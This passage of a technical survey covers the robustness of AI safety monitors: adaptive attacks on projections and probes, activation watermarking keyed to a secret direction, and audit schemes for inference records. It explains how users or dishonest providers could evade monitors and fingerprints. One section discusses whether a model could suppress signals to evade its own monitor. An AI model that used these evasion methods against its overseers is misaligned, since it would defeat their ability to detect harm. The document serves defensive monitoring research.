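Hardt and Woodruff's theorem, which rules out private answers to polynomially many queries, is consistent with this, because t answers take about √t copies, which eventually use up all the rows. Cohen and Stemmer show that a copy with relative error α needs about 1/α² rows, so k rows make about α²k copies, which support about (α²k)² answers. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.1, there are 100 copies of 100 rows each and about 10,000 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method of reading a fixed projection can answer far more than k² queries at constant accuracy.

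### Answering from a few copies at random

Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that adding noise to the answers isn't always necessary. Each answer can instead come from a small random sample of the data, as long as there are few possible answers. If the dataset is replaced with c copies of a sketch, and one copy, chosen at random each time, answers yes or no, then t answers reveal at most 4t/c nats about all the copies together, or 4t/c² per copy. For a million answers and 10,000 copies, this is 0.04 nats per copy, too little for an input to depend much on any one copy. Each copy gives only about 100 of the million answers, and the querier can't tell which.

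Limiting answers to a few possible values matters because an estimate with many digits could identify the copy it came from. In general, if each of t answers uses w copies and has |Y| possible values, the number of copies has to grow like w√(t|Y|), compared with wt if every answer used w new copies.

One copy's vote is wrong too often to rely on, so a monitor would take a majority vote of several copies. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 31 votes has less than a 1% chance of being wrong even once in a million answers. Using 31 votes also reveals up to 31 times as much information as using one, so the monitor needs √31, or about 5.6, times as many copies to offset this. It still reads only 31 copies per answer, whereas the private median described above reads all of them. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) similarly avoids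 reading every copy by sampling a few for each answer and combining their estimates privately.

### A million answers with 20 changes

We can compare the methods using the published count described above, which gives a million answers and visibly changes 20 times. The numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

| Defence | Copies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New copy for every answer | 1,000,000 | A limit on the number of answers |
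| Sketch switching | 21 | A limit on the number of changes |
| Private median for every answer | 1,000 | A limit on the number of answers; most fresh copies are right on any fixed input |
| One random copy's vote per answer | 1,400 | The same, and few possible answers |
| Private median only when the answer changes | 5 | A limit on the number of changes; most fresh copies are right on any fixed input |

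All five methods also assume that the querier sees only the published answers and that every copy in use has processed all the data it needs. If the answer could change every time, sketch switching would need a million copies and the last method would need 1,000.

The missing constants can reverse the ranking of the defences. With the explicit constants in Hassidim and colleagues' proof, and its failure parameter set to 1%, a private median that changes a million times needs more than a billion copies. It would overtake the simplest defence only after several trillion answers. A careful implementation would probably need far fewer copies than the proof requires, but the figure of 1,000 describes how the number of copies grows, not how many a working system would need.

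The activation's width also limits how many copies are worth storing. Sixty-four copies with 64 rows each store 4,096 numbers, as many as the activation itself contains. Beyond that point, a monitor that checks single activations would do better to store the whole activation, which leaves no null space to exploit. Storing hundreds of copies makes sense only when the vector they summarise is much longer, such as a set of counts covering all of a service's traffic.

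### Reading the same sketch more carefully

A designer can sometimes get most of the benefit of separate copies from a single sketch by changing how the answer is computed. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) does this for CountSketch, the sketch described earlier for finding heavy entries. The standard method estimates an entry by taking the rows it affects, one in each of ℓ groups, undoing their random signs and computing the median of the results.

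Cohen and colleagues showed that the median fails after a number of queries proportional to ℓ. In their simulations with 100 groups, about 500 queries were enough to build an input whose false signal was as large as the sketch's ordinary noise. The replacement uses only signs. A heavy entry dominates almost all the rows it affects, so the signs of those rows nearly always match the entry's own, whereas for a light entry they match about half the time. The responder counts the matches, adds noise and reports the entry if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.

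The noise is essential, because counting signs exactly fails about as quickly as the median does. With noise, the method withstands on the order of ℓ² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also conserves its privacy budget by using it only when it reports an entry, and only for the rows that supported the report. A row that reaches its limit drops out of later counts. Queries that lead to no report use none of the budget, much as repeated answers in sketch switching don't use up a sketch.

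Hiding single rows also takes less space than hiding whole copies. For vectors with up to 100 heavy entries, the sketch is about ten times smaller than one built from private medians over complete CountSketches. Cohen and colleagues did have to change the original sketch slightly by drawing all the rows independently, because the theorem that links privacy to near-independence requires it.

### Noise and rounding on a probe

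All these guarantees protect random choices, and a trained linear probe contains almost none. Its usual training problem has a single best solution, so two probes trained on the same examples from different starting points end up with nearly the same direction w. Training a second probe therefore adds almost no fresh randomness. Training a secret random direction into the model would give the probe a random component that could be kept hidden. Developers can still make a probe's answers less revealing without this step, but the guarantees would not apply.

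For random projections, Cohen and Stemmer's analysis supports adding noise. With 10,000 rows, the projection's own error is about 1% of the vector's length. If users accept an error of 10%, the noise can be several times larger than the error it has to hide. A probe leaves no such room for noise, because the querier wants to learn w, and all the variation in the scores comes from w. Noise large enough to hide w would also hide the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

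A rough calculation shows how poor the exchange is. Suppose scores for harmless and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives 1% false positives and 10% misses.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Misses at 1% false positives | Queries needed to estimate w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.25 × |
| 1 | 41% | 2 × |

The last column assumes a querier that can submit any vector and estimates w by multiplying each input by its score and averaging the results. Its inputs produce the same spread of scores as ordinary prompts. If developers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and kept the same threshold, false positives would rise to 1.9%. Real scores aren't exactly normal, so developers would have to measure the losses for a particular probe.

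Fresh noise also helps an attacker who retries the same prompt. A monitor without randomness gives a repeated prompt the same verdict, apart from rounding differences. If fresh noise lets a certain harmful prompt through one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. A limit on blocked requests reduces this risk too. If the service suspends the account at the third block, the chance falls to 27%.

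Rounding alone protects even less, since a verdict is already a score rounded to one bit. Rounding, clipping or adding noise to the best estimate doesn't stop even the more efficient of Cohen and Stemmer's attacks while the projection stays fixed. Rounding helps in sketch switching because the algorithm also keeps its old answer and the true value can't change often. But a querier who can choose inputs on both sides of a threshold can make a rounded answer change with every query.

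### Delayed and withheld verdicts

Delaying verdicts stops the querier from adjusting its inputs one at a time. But in the attack on CountSketch's median, only the last input depends on earlier answers, and Cohen and colleagues note that someone could prepare such an input just by watching the sketch in normal operation. The quadratic attack by Ahmadian and colleagues also sends all its queries in one batch. If the same projection is still in use after the verdicts come out, the delay only postpones the problem.

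Delaying verdicts works much better when the projection is also replaced. Beimel and colleagues define a "blinking" adversary, which sees the accumulated answers only when the algorithm refreshes its randomness. Between refreshes, the adversary's inputs can't depend on the randomness in use. If a service released a million verdicts in 20 batches and used a new projection for each batch, each projection would therefore only need to be large enough for 50,000 inputs fixed in advance. This suits audits and periodic reviews, but not a monitor that has to stop a harmful answer before the batch ends.

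Withholding verdicts reduces the number of answers that anyone can learn from. If 99% of a million verdicts stay hidden, the 10,000 visible ones would require a private median over about 100 copies, instead of 1,000 for the full million. This benefit disappears if the hidden verdicts leak another way, for example because developers train the model on the transcripts the monitor flagged.

### Replacing the projection

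Beimel and colleagues also show how to run a defence indefinitely. The algorithm keeps about √T copies, gives T answers, and then restarts every copy with new randomness, which renews the privacy budget. Giving a million answers in 100 periods of 10,000 requires only about 100 copies at a time. The full run creates about 10,000 copies, compared with 1,000 without restarts, so restarting saves memory but uses more computation.

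Cohen and Stemmer suggest studying the same idea for predictors built on a compressed layer. Periodically replacing the compression, while keeping the predictor accurate on its intended inputs, might make the directions a querier learned from earlier answers less useful. They don't prove how well this would work, but their quadratic limit doesn't apply to a projection that changes.

Replacing the projection removes blind spots that compression created, but not those of the probe itself. If a monitor stores Ax and estimates the probe's score w·x as (Aw)·(Ax), the estimate equals w·x on average for a suitably scaled random A. An input hidden in the null space of one projection will probably show up under the next, but an input with a low w·x gets a low score on average however often the projection is replaced. A training process that received a score from a new projection at every step could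 average over the projections and learn to lower w·x.

The work needed to replace a projection depends on the monitor that uses it. For a linear probe, developers only have to recompute Aw, which takes 262,144 multiplications when A has 64 rows and activations have a width of 4,096. A neural network trained on the old projected values can't use the new ones, so developers have to retrain it. They need either the stored full activations of the training examples or another run of the model on all of them. Storing one activation for each of 100,000 examples takes about 0.8 gigabytes, but storing one for every token of long prompts takes far more.

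Developers also have to reset the threshold, because scores computed from the new projection have different errors. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 9,900 harmless examples. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points requires about 100,000. Developers can reuse the same examples for each new projection if they have kept the activations.

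Stored projections can't be converted to a new matrix because the original activations are gone. Searching old records therefore requires keeping the old matrix and its classifier, and a querier who has learned that matrix's null space can still exploit it in those records. For fingerprints, a verifier can avoid some of this by drawing the projection only after the provider has committed to its record.

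## Monitors keyed to a secret direction

A trained probe contains almost no randomness that a provider could keep secret, so anyone with similar training examples can train a similar probe and test prompts against it. A provider can make this harder by choosing a random direction, keeping it secret, and training the model to use it.

### The method may be public if the key is secret

The idea comes from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. Two of them are that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm, and that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices that many people have to carry and might lose in battle. Cryptographers now call the rule about secrecy Kerckhoffs's principle, by which they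 mean that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key, and an ordinary probe has no such key.

### Training a model to use a random direction

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, give the monitor a key. A secret seed generates a vector w of independent normally distributed numbers, as long as the activation h. The monitor measures their cosine similarity,

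c = h·w / (‖h‖‖w‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before training, w is unrelated to harm. In a model of width 3,584, such as Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between a random w and a given activation has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. For the same reason, an opponent who guesses a direction has about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a cosine above 0.1 with the true one.

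Fine-tuning then ties w to harmful responses. For each token t from the point where harmful content begins, the loss is

KLₜ − λrₜcₜ if the response is harmful, and KLₜ + λrₜcₜ if it is harmless.

KLₜ measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original, λ sets the strength of the watermark, and rₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the response. Lowering this loss raises the cosine in harmful responses and reduces it in harmless ones, while the KL term keeps the model's output nearly unchanged. Aremu and colleagues describe the harmless activations as being at right angles to w, but the loss as printed keeps falling as their cosine drops below zero. Another language model marks where the harmful content starts, so some of its mistakes carry over to the monitor.

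In use, the monitor averages cₜ over the response and raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold. The provider sets the threshold using harmless responses kept out of training. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that 99% of those responses' averages stay below. The check needs about as much computation as a linear probe.

### How often harmful responses escape

The main tests use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Aremu and colleagues compare the watermark with two guard models (separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe) and with an unkeyed probe trained on the same data. One of the five test sets, BeaverTails, is a public collection of harmful and harmless exchanges. The other four contain prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, and nobody had adapted them to any of the monitors. The table gives the share of cases that each monitor missed at a 1%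 false positive rate.

| Test set | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Unkeyed probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 33% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The watermark missed the fewest cases on three sets, but the unkeyed probe did better on BeaverTails and clearly better on Jailbroken. The BeaverTails rate is probably a share of all prompts rather than of harmful responses, because with no monitor it was 64% rather than 100%.

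Some of the gaps are small relative to the number of cases. The Multilingual rates for the watermark and the two guards exactly match 14, 16 and 27 misses out of 41. If the set has 41 responses, the watermark missed two fewer than Qwen3Guard. The probe's rate doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 41, so it probably comes from a different set of responses.

The fine-tuning probably gave the watermark its advantage in this table by making harmful responses easier to separate, while the probe had to work with the activations as they were. Secrecy can't explain the advantage, because these prompts didn't use knowledge of any monitor. Running the same fine-tuning with a published direction would show how much of the benefit comes from training alone.

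### What the secret adds

Aremu and colleagues tested the key itself by assuming an attacker who knows the whole method, builds a copy of the monitored model with a different key, and keeps the prompts that succeed on the copy. They compared several keys, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for each. Prompts chosen against one key evaded that key's detector most often, but sometimes evaded the others too. Some harmful responses seem to produce a weak signal whatever the direction is, and changing the key would not help detect them.

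Adaptation did not always help the attacker. On the AutoDAN set, 68% of harmful responses escaped detection without adaptation, but only 37% did when the attacker had optimised the prompts against a copy with another key. The two rates may cover different responses. An attacker who knows the method can still use the unadapted prompts, so 68% is the safer figure to plan with.

Prompts developed on another company's model, Mistral-7B, appeared to do far worse, with evasion rates between 0.2% and 13%. The low rates probably count undetected harmful responses as a share of all prompts sent, including many that produced nothing harmful. The lowest can't be shares of harmful responses alone, because a detector that caught 99.5% of those at a 1% false positive rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.985, but the reported AUROC for that test is 0.93.

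### The cost in ability, and telling 20 secrets apart

Fine-tuning changes the model that every customer uses. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.2% to 77.1%, and accuracy on harder mathematics fell from 22.4% to 19.8%. Scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than two points, and two of them rose. Seven points is a lot to lose for a monitor that most users will never trigger, when an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the score on an instruction-following test fell by only half a point, but that score had hardly changed in the smaller model either.

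One model can have several secret directions. Aremu and colleagues taught a model invented private details about 20 fictional people and assigned each person a separate direction, as a provider might do for each of 20 policies. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the signals barely interfere. The highest of the 20 scores identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

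The detectors also caught about 80% of disclosures at a reported false positive rate of one in 10,000. The experiment seems too small to establish a rate that low, because it had only about 2,000 test prompts. Even if all had been harmless and none had raised an alert, the true rate could be as high as one in 670 (at 95% confidence).

### An attacker who gets no feedback

The attacker in this threat model is a user who can send any number of prompts and read the responses, but cannot see activations, gradients or the monitor's verdicts. The attacker wins only by obtaining harmful content without triggering a single alert, so a weak detector is more useful than its miss rate suggests. If each harmful response escapes detection with probability 0.68, independently of the others, ten in a row escape about 2% of the time. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds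 one kind of prompt that escapes detection will probably keep using it.

Alerts on harmless users add up in the same way. At a 1% false positive rate, a person who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 63% chance of at least one alert, so a provider could not suspend accounts after a single alert.

Aremu and colleagues do not prove that a stronger attack would fail. They also suggest using the method on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can watermark a private copy of such a model, so that attackers know the original but not the copy. But if the provider publishes the watermarked weights, attackers can read the activations, which the threat model rules out.

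### If verdicts become visible

A provider that blocks responses or suspends accounts reveals some of its monitor's verdicts. Nobody has tested activation watermarking under these conditions, but work on other watermarks gives some idea of what to expect.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), a paper on watermarks in program code, notes that any detector with a yes-or-no answer can guide someone trying to remove the mark. It proposes letting only the provider run the detector. The closest parallel to a secret direction is in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026), which studies image watermarks that a provider hides using one secret matrix for every image. An earlier proof had shown that no efficient removal method beats adding random noise if the attacker never sees the detector's answers.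 Lee and Chang showed that answers to one batch of queries are enough to reconstruct the matrix, which then exposes every other image from the same provider.

Their repair keeps the long-term secret but combines it with a new one for each image. The image contains the new secret in hidden form, and the detector uses the long-term secret to recover it. They prove that an attacker with one batch of answers can then do at most negligibly better than adding random noise √2 times as large as its own change to the image. The proof does not cover queries that depend on earlier answers.

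For language models, reconstructing w from verdicts should be harder than reconstructing the matrix, because a user can alter every pixel of an image but can only choose the words in a prompt. But the repair is hard to apply to them. Activation watermarking builds the direction into the weights, so using a new direction for every response would require a model that can align with whichever one it receives as input, and that model would have the secret in its own activations.

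A user may not need to know w to evade the monitor. If the monitor misses 37% of harmful responses, a user who can see its verdicts and retry will need fewer than three attempts on average, assuming attempts are independent. At such miss rates, keeping w secret matters less than what the provider does after the first alert.

### If the adversary is the model

A user never sees the secret direction w, but training has shaped the model's weights around it. No experiment has tested whether a model could use this to evade its own keyed monitor, so the argument has to rest on related results.

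Anyone who can compare the weights with the original model's can probably find the direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. The average difference between their activations and the original model's, on the first few tokens of unrelated text, revealed the subject of the training. Mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed this trace. On harmful text, a watermark should be easier to find than such a trace, because its loss directly rewards movement along w. Mixing in other data would not remove that movement without removing the signal the monitor needs.

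Image recognition offers a precedent. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) trained a secret signature into a classifier and detected manipulated images by their cosine similarity to it, with an AUROC above 0.98. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) found that someone who had the network but not the signature could estimate the signature and evade the detector. The designers then amended the defence, and Carlini did not test the new version.

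A language model in use can't inspect its own weights in this way, so it would have to sense or control the relevant part of its activations while answering. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could learn some such control from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) held the visible text constant and concluded that simpler mechanisms could explain the earlier success.

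Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They showed ten open models a score computed from their own activations on a fixed sentence, and asked them to raise or lower it over 30 turns. Many of the scores used partly random directions, so they are a fair stand-in for a secret w. Seven models showed no control. For the other three, scores in the "raise" and "lower" conditions differed by at most about 2 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. When the scores came from monitors for deception and five other concepts, one of eight models learned to raise the score and none learned to lower it.

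These models had up to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones. Baldelli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which telling models not to think of a named concept weakened its trace until probes missed it in most trials. No one could give a model a similar instruction about a random direction, because it has no name. But the model could still try to suppress the thought of doing harm, which the watermark also depends on.

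Further training is the more serious concern. The KL term teaches the model to keep its output the same while adding a component along w, so the output depends little or not at all on that component. Later training could remove it without making the model worse at anything, and ordinary updates might erode it even without pressure to evade the monitor. If the monitor's verdicts entered the reward, training would favour removing it. A keyed direction is harder for a user to discover than the direction of a concept the model actually uses, but training may remove it more easily, because losing a direction the model uses could also damage its behaviour.

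### One key for life or a series of keys

Kerckhoffs observed that once an enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message encrypted with the same key. A watermark key kept for the life of a model carries the same risk. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, limits how long every key is used, partly to limit how much material an opponent can collect about it. It recommends using a secret key to authenticate new data for at most two years, then keeping it for up to three more years only to check older records. A provider that stores activations would similarly need to keep the old direction after replacing it, since only that direction can score activations from the old model.

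Replacing an ordinary projection takes a fraction of a second of computation, but replacing w means fine-tuning the model again. Aremu and colleagues needed about 4 hours on one graphics processor for the 7-billion-parameter model, so a new key every month would take about 48 hours a year. With the same data, a model 100 times larger would need very roughly 400 hours per key, which a large provider could afford. The provider would also have to set a new threshold using new responses, repeat its safety and ability tests, and replace every running copy of the model, which would probably cost more than the fine-tuning. It should start from the unwatermarked original each time so that losses like the one in mathematics don't accumulate.

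NIST accepts keeping keys in use longer where replacing them is very expensive, and warns that frequent changes can increase the risk if the process is error-prone. Kerckhoffs likewise thought that being able to change keys was essential, but that the advantage was deceptive and an army should not count on it during a long campaign.

A provider could spread the work of training by training several directions for the same policy at once and using them one after another. The squared cosines between an activation and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, which limits how strong each signal can be. With 20 directions of equal strength, each cosine is at most 1/√20, or 0.22, which is still 13 times the 0.017 expected by chance. Nobody has tried this, and the 20-person experiment is only partly comparable because each response there had to align with one direction.

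A new key would help most against users who have learned something about the old one from visible verdicts. It would not help with responses that give a weak signal under every key. It also would not hide the secret direction from the training process, which has to receive each new direction to build it into the weights.

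## Compressed logs and checks chosen after the record is fixed

If a provider records its model's activity, someone can check it long after the model has answered. If the checker chooses the test only after the record is final, nobody can fit the activity to the test. The first obstacle is storage. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the final activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take up 6.7 terabytes for Llama 3.1 70B. Each of the 410 million tokens has 8,192 activation values at two bytes each, or 16,384 bytes in total. This covers only one of the model's 80 layers. The text itself, at four bytes per token, fits in 1.6 gigabytes.

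### A fingerprint of the largest entries

TOPLOC keeps 128 numbers for every 32 new tokens. The provider generates its answer, finds the 128 entries with the largest magnitudes in the final activations, and notes each one's position and value. Storing these directly would take 6 bytes per entry, 4 for the position and 2 for the value. Ong and colleagues avoid storing the positions by finding a polynomial that has the right value at each of them. A polynomial of degree 127 can pass through any 128 points, and it has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. Another 2 bytes store the modulus for the arithmetic, so every 32 tokens take 258 bytes, which reduces the 6.7 terabytes to 3.3 gigabytes.

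In a small example, the log has two entries, 7 at position 2 and 4 at position 5, and arithmetic is modulo 11, so only remainders after division by 11 count. The polynomial is P(x) = 9 + 10x, because P(2) = 29 leaves remainder 7 and P(5) = 59 leaves remainder 4. The provider stores only the coefficients 9 and 10. The polynomial also gives 6 at position 3, but this value is meaningless because the provider recorded nothing there.

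The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and answer together, finds its own 128 largest entries, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. Computers store these numbers as an exponent, which sets the scale, and a mantissa, which holds the digits. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

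Ong and colleagues use the largest entries because rounding affects them least. At the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 queries, exponents matched for 99.5% of the top 128 entries and 91.5% of all 4,096.

| What the provider ran | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on other hardware or with other attention software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
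| Another model | At least 125 |

With a threshold of 38, TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing errors from the same experiments, so the result shows a wide separation in their data, not a measured error rate. Preliminary tests with 8-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used to save money, showed a much smaller separation.

### A fingerprint from a random projection

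Activation-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues described at the start, stores a random projection instead. For each logged token, the provider sends Pa, where a is the activation and P is a matrix with k perpendicular rows that both sides generate from a shared seed. The verifier computes its own activation â, averages the distance between Pa and Pâ over several tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different hardware.

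Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models. The hardest was Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which honest runs on different hardware differed most. The table gives the AUROC for detecting two cost-saving changes to this model.

| Tokens checked | Weights reduced to 4 bits | Stored attention values reduced to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
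| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the provider and verifier used different types of graphics processor, the fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit attention values almost perfectly, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. For Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. The fingerprint can't detect changes in how the provider picks words from the model's output probabilities. When the provider used a slightly higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, the method did no better than chance at false positive rates below 1%.

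### What a provider can do with the seed

Because the provider in Activation-DiFR knows P before it computes anything, it could run a different model and still pass if the activations differed from the correct ones only in the null space of P. More simply, it could train a small model to predict only the k numbers in Pâ.

Ong and colleagues consider a similar attack on TOPLOC, in which a small model imitates the large model's final activations. They think the attack is unlikely to work, because a small model that could do this reliably would be about as capable as the large one. This argument is reasonable when the small model has to match the large entries of the whole activation, wherever they occur, but less convincing when it has to match 8 combinations of entries that the provider knows in advance. Neither paper tests such an attack on a projection.

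A provider could write an answer with a small model and then run the correct model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model processes finished text with 3 to 5 times the throughput it has when generating, so this would cost perhaps a fifth to a third as much as generating the answer with the correct model. Ong and colleagues list this method among the things TOPLOC can't detect. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider would save nothing because it would have to run the correct model anyway, but their throughput figure suggests it could still save money.

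### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication shows most clearly why the order of events matters. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C for three n × n matrices. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. A check that Freivalds published in 1977 draws a vector r of random 0s and 1s and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

This takes three products of a matrix and a vector. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

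Suppose n = 2, A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 2], where semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [4 4; 10 8], but the provider submits C = [5 3; 10 8]. There are four possible vectors.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (5, 10) | Fails |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (3, 8) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 18) | Passes |

The check exposes this C with probability 1/2, and any other wrong product with at least that probability. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Once all the entries of r except rⱼ are chosen, row i of Dr is a fixed number plus d·rⱼ, which is zero for at most one of the two values of rⱼ. So a wrong product passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and ten independent checks with probability at most 1/1,024.

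If the provider knows beforehand that r will be (1, 0), it needs to get only the first column of C right. It can submit [4 0; 10 0], which passes with certainty. Using ten known vectors would not help much for large matrices, because the provider needs only a nonzero D that maps all ten to zero. A random projection has the same weakness if the provider knows its null space.

Fresh vectors remove the weakness however many earlier checks the provider has seen. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows that if each vector is fresh with probability λ and otherwise comes from the exchange between the two sides, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 − λ/2. When λ = 1/2, this bound is 3/4.

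A single check can be much more reliable if r has more possible values. *Maverick* (2026) uses arithmetic modulo a large prime p, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in 10¹⁸ for p near 2⁶¹. *Maverick* also notes that the method saves no computation when B is a single vector, as it is when a model generates one token for one user. The verifier could compute rᵀA once and reuse it for many vectors, but it would then have to keep r secret, and anyone who sees the verdicts could gradually learn r, as with a fixed projection.

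### Fixing a record without sending it

The provider must not be able to change its record after it sees the test. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design for checking results from an untrusted graphics processor. A protected module copies the submitted data into its own memory before it derives the random challenge, so the check doesn't change if the untrusted machine later overwrites its data.

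When the record is too large to copy, the provider can send a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value for which nobody can feasibly find other matching data. The provider hashes each piece of the record, then hashes the results together in groups until one value remains, and publishes that value. To reveal one piece later, the provider sends it with the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, and the verifier uses them to recompute the published value. With a million pieces, groups of two and 32-byte hashes, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), the provider commits to a matrix product C before the verifier picks its random values.

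The same order would repair part of the weakness in Activation-DiFR. The provider would commit to its full activations, the verifier would then announce the seed, and the provider would send the projections. The verifier could ask the provider to reveal the full activations for a few random tokens, to confirm that the projections came from the committed activations. Because the activations are fixed before the projection matrix is chosen, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee applies again. If an activation is wrong by a vector e, a projection with 8 random Gaussian rows, scaled to preserve lengths on average, has about a one in ten million chance of shrinking e to less than a tenth of its length.

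The provider would have to keep its activations until the seed arrives, because recomputing them could round a bit differently, and a single changed bit would change the hash. The verifier should therefore announce seeds often. A late seed would not stop a provider that runs the correct model over text from somewhere else.

### Sealing a whole computation and proving parts of it

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies this order to every layer of a model. It divides the computation into chunks (163 for Llama-2-70B), and the provider commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. Because neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, the provider can't present one version of the activations as the output of a chunk and another as the input of the next.

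Only then does a random challenge select some of the chunks. For each one, the provider gives a cryptographic proof that the registered weights turn the committed input into the committed output. It always proves the first and last chunks too, which tie the record to the prompt and the answer. That leaves M = 161 chunks to sample from. If b of them are invalid and the challenge selects s, the chance of missing all the invalid ones is

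q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from M. For b = 1, this is simply 1 − s/M.

| Invalid chunks | Chunks selected | Chance of selecting an invalid one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 12.4% |
| 8 | 20 | 66.3% |
| 80 | 3 | 87.5% |

Lim and Yong selected three chunks in their test, so an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single invalid chunk. If the provider repeats the same cheat and each audit draws a new sample, k audits find it with probability 1 − (158/161)ᵏ. It takes 37 audits to reach 50% and 160 to reach 95%. A provider that tampers with only one request faces only one draw. Lim and Yong can also prove twelve requests together in 182 seconds, 6.5 times faster than separately, but those twelve share one draw.

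Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider that replaces much of the computation to save money, but poor at catching a single altered step. The first row of the table is the relevant one for someone worried about one dangerous answer.

The method is also slow. For one short request to the 70-billion-parameter model, running the model in the integer arithmetic that the proofs require took 13.5 hours, and sealing the record and proving five chunks took another 21 minutes. Verification took 46 seconds and didn't need the weights. The proof covers the integer version of the model, not the ordinary one. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 85% of positions.

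### Why the challenge must come from outside

Computing the challenge by hashing the commitment, as cryptographers often do, means no second party needs to be online, but here it allows what Lim and Yong call grinding. A provider can fabricate a boundary, commit to it, see which chunks the hash selects, and start again if any of them is invalid.

In a test on GPT-2, each grinding attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. With two invalid chunks among 25 and ten selected, an honest challenge would select at least one invalid chunk 65% of the time. A provider that retried until the challenge missed both needed three attempts on average. Larger samples don't help much, because even if a challenge missed only one time in a thousand, a thousand attempts would take 12.5 seconds.

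The challenge should therefore come from the auditor, or from a public source of random numbers, after an independent service has recorded the commitment. Lim and Yong add that the service must accept only one commitment per request. A provider would have the same advantage as before if it could register many commitments and pick one later, choose which public random number to use, or refuse a bad challenge and retry under a new request number.

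If neither side trusts the other to pick the numbers, they can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and they combine the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The side that reveals last could still refuse to reveal its number when it dislikes the result, so a refusal has to count as a failed audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses such a protocol to fill in fields of network packets, and it would work for challenges too.

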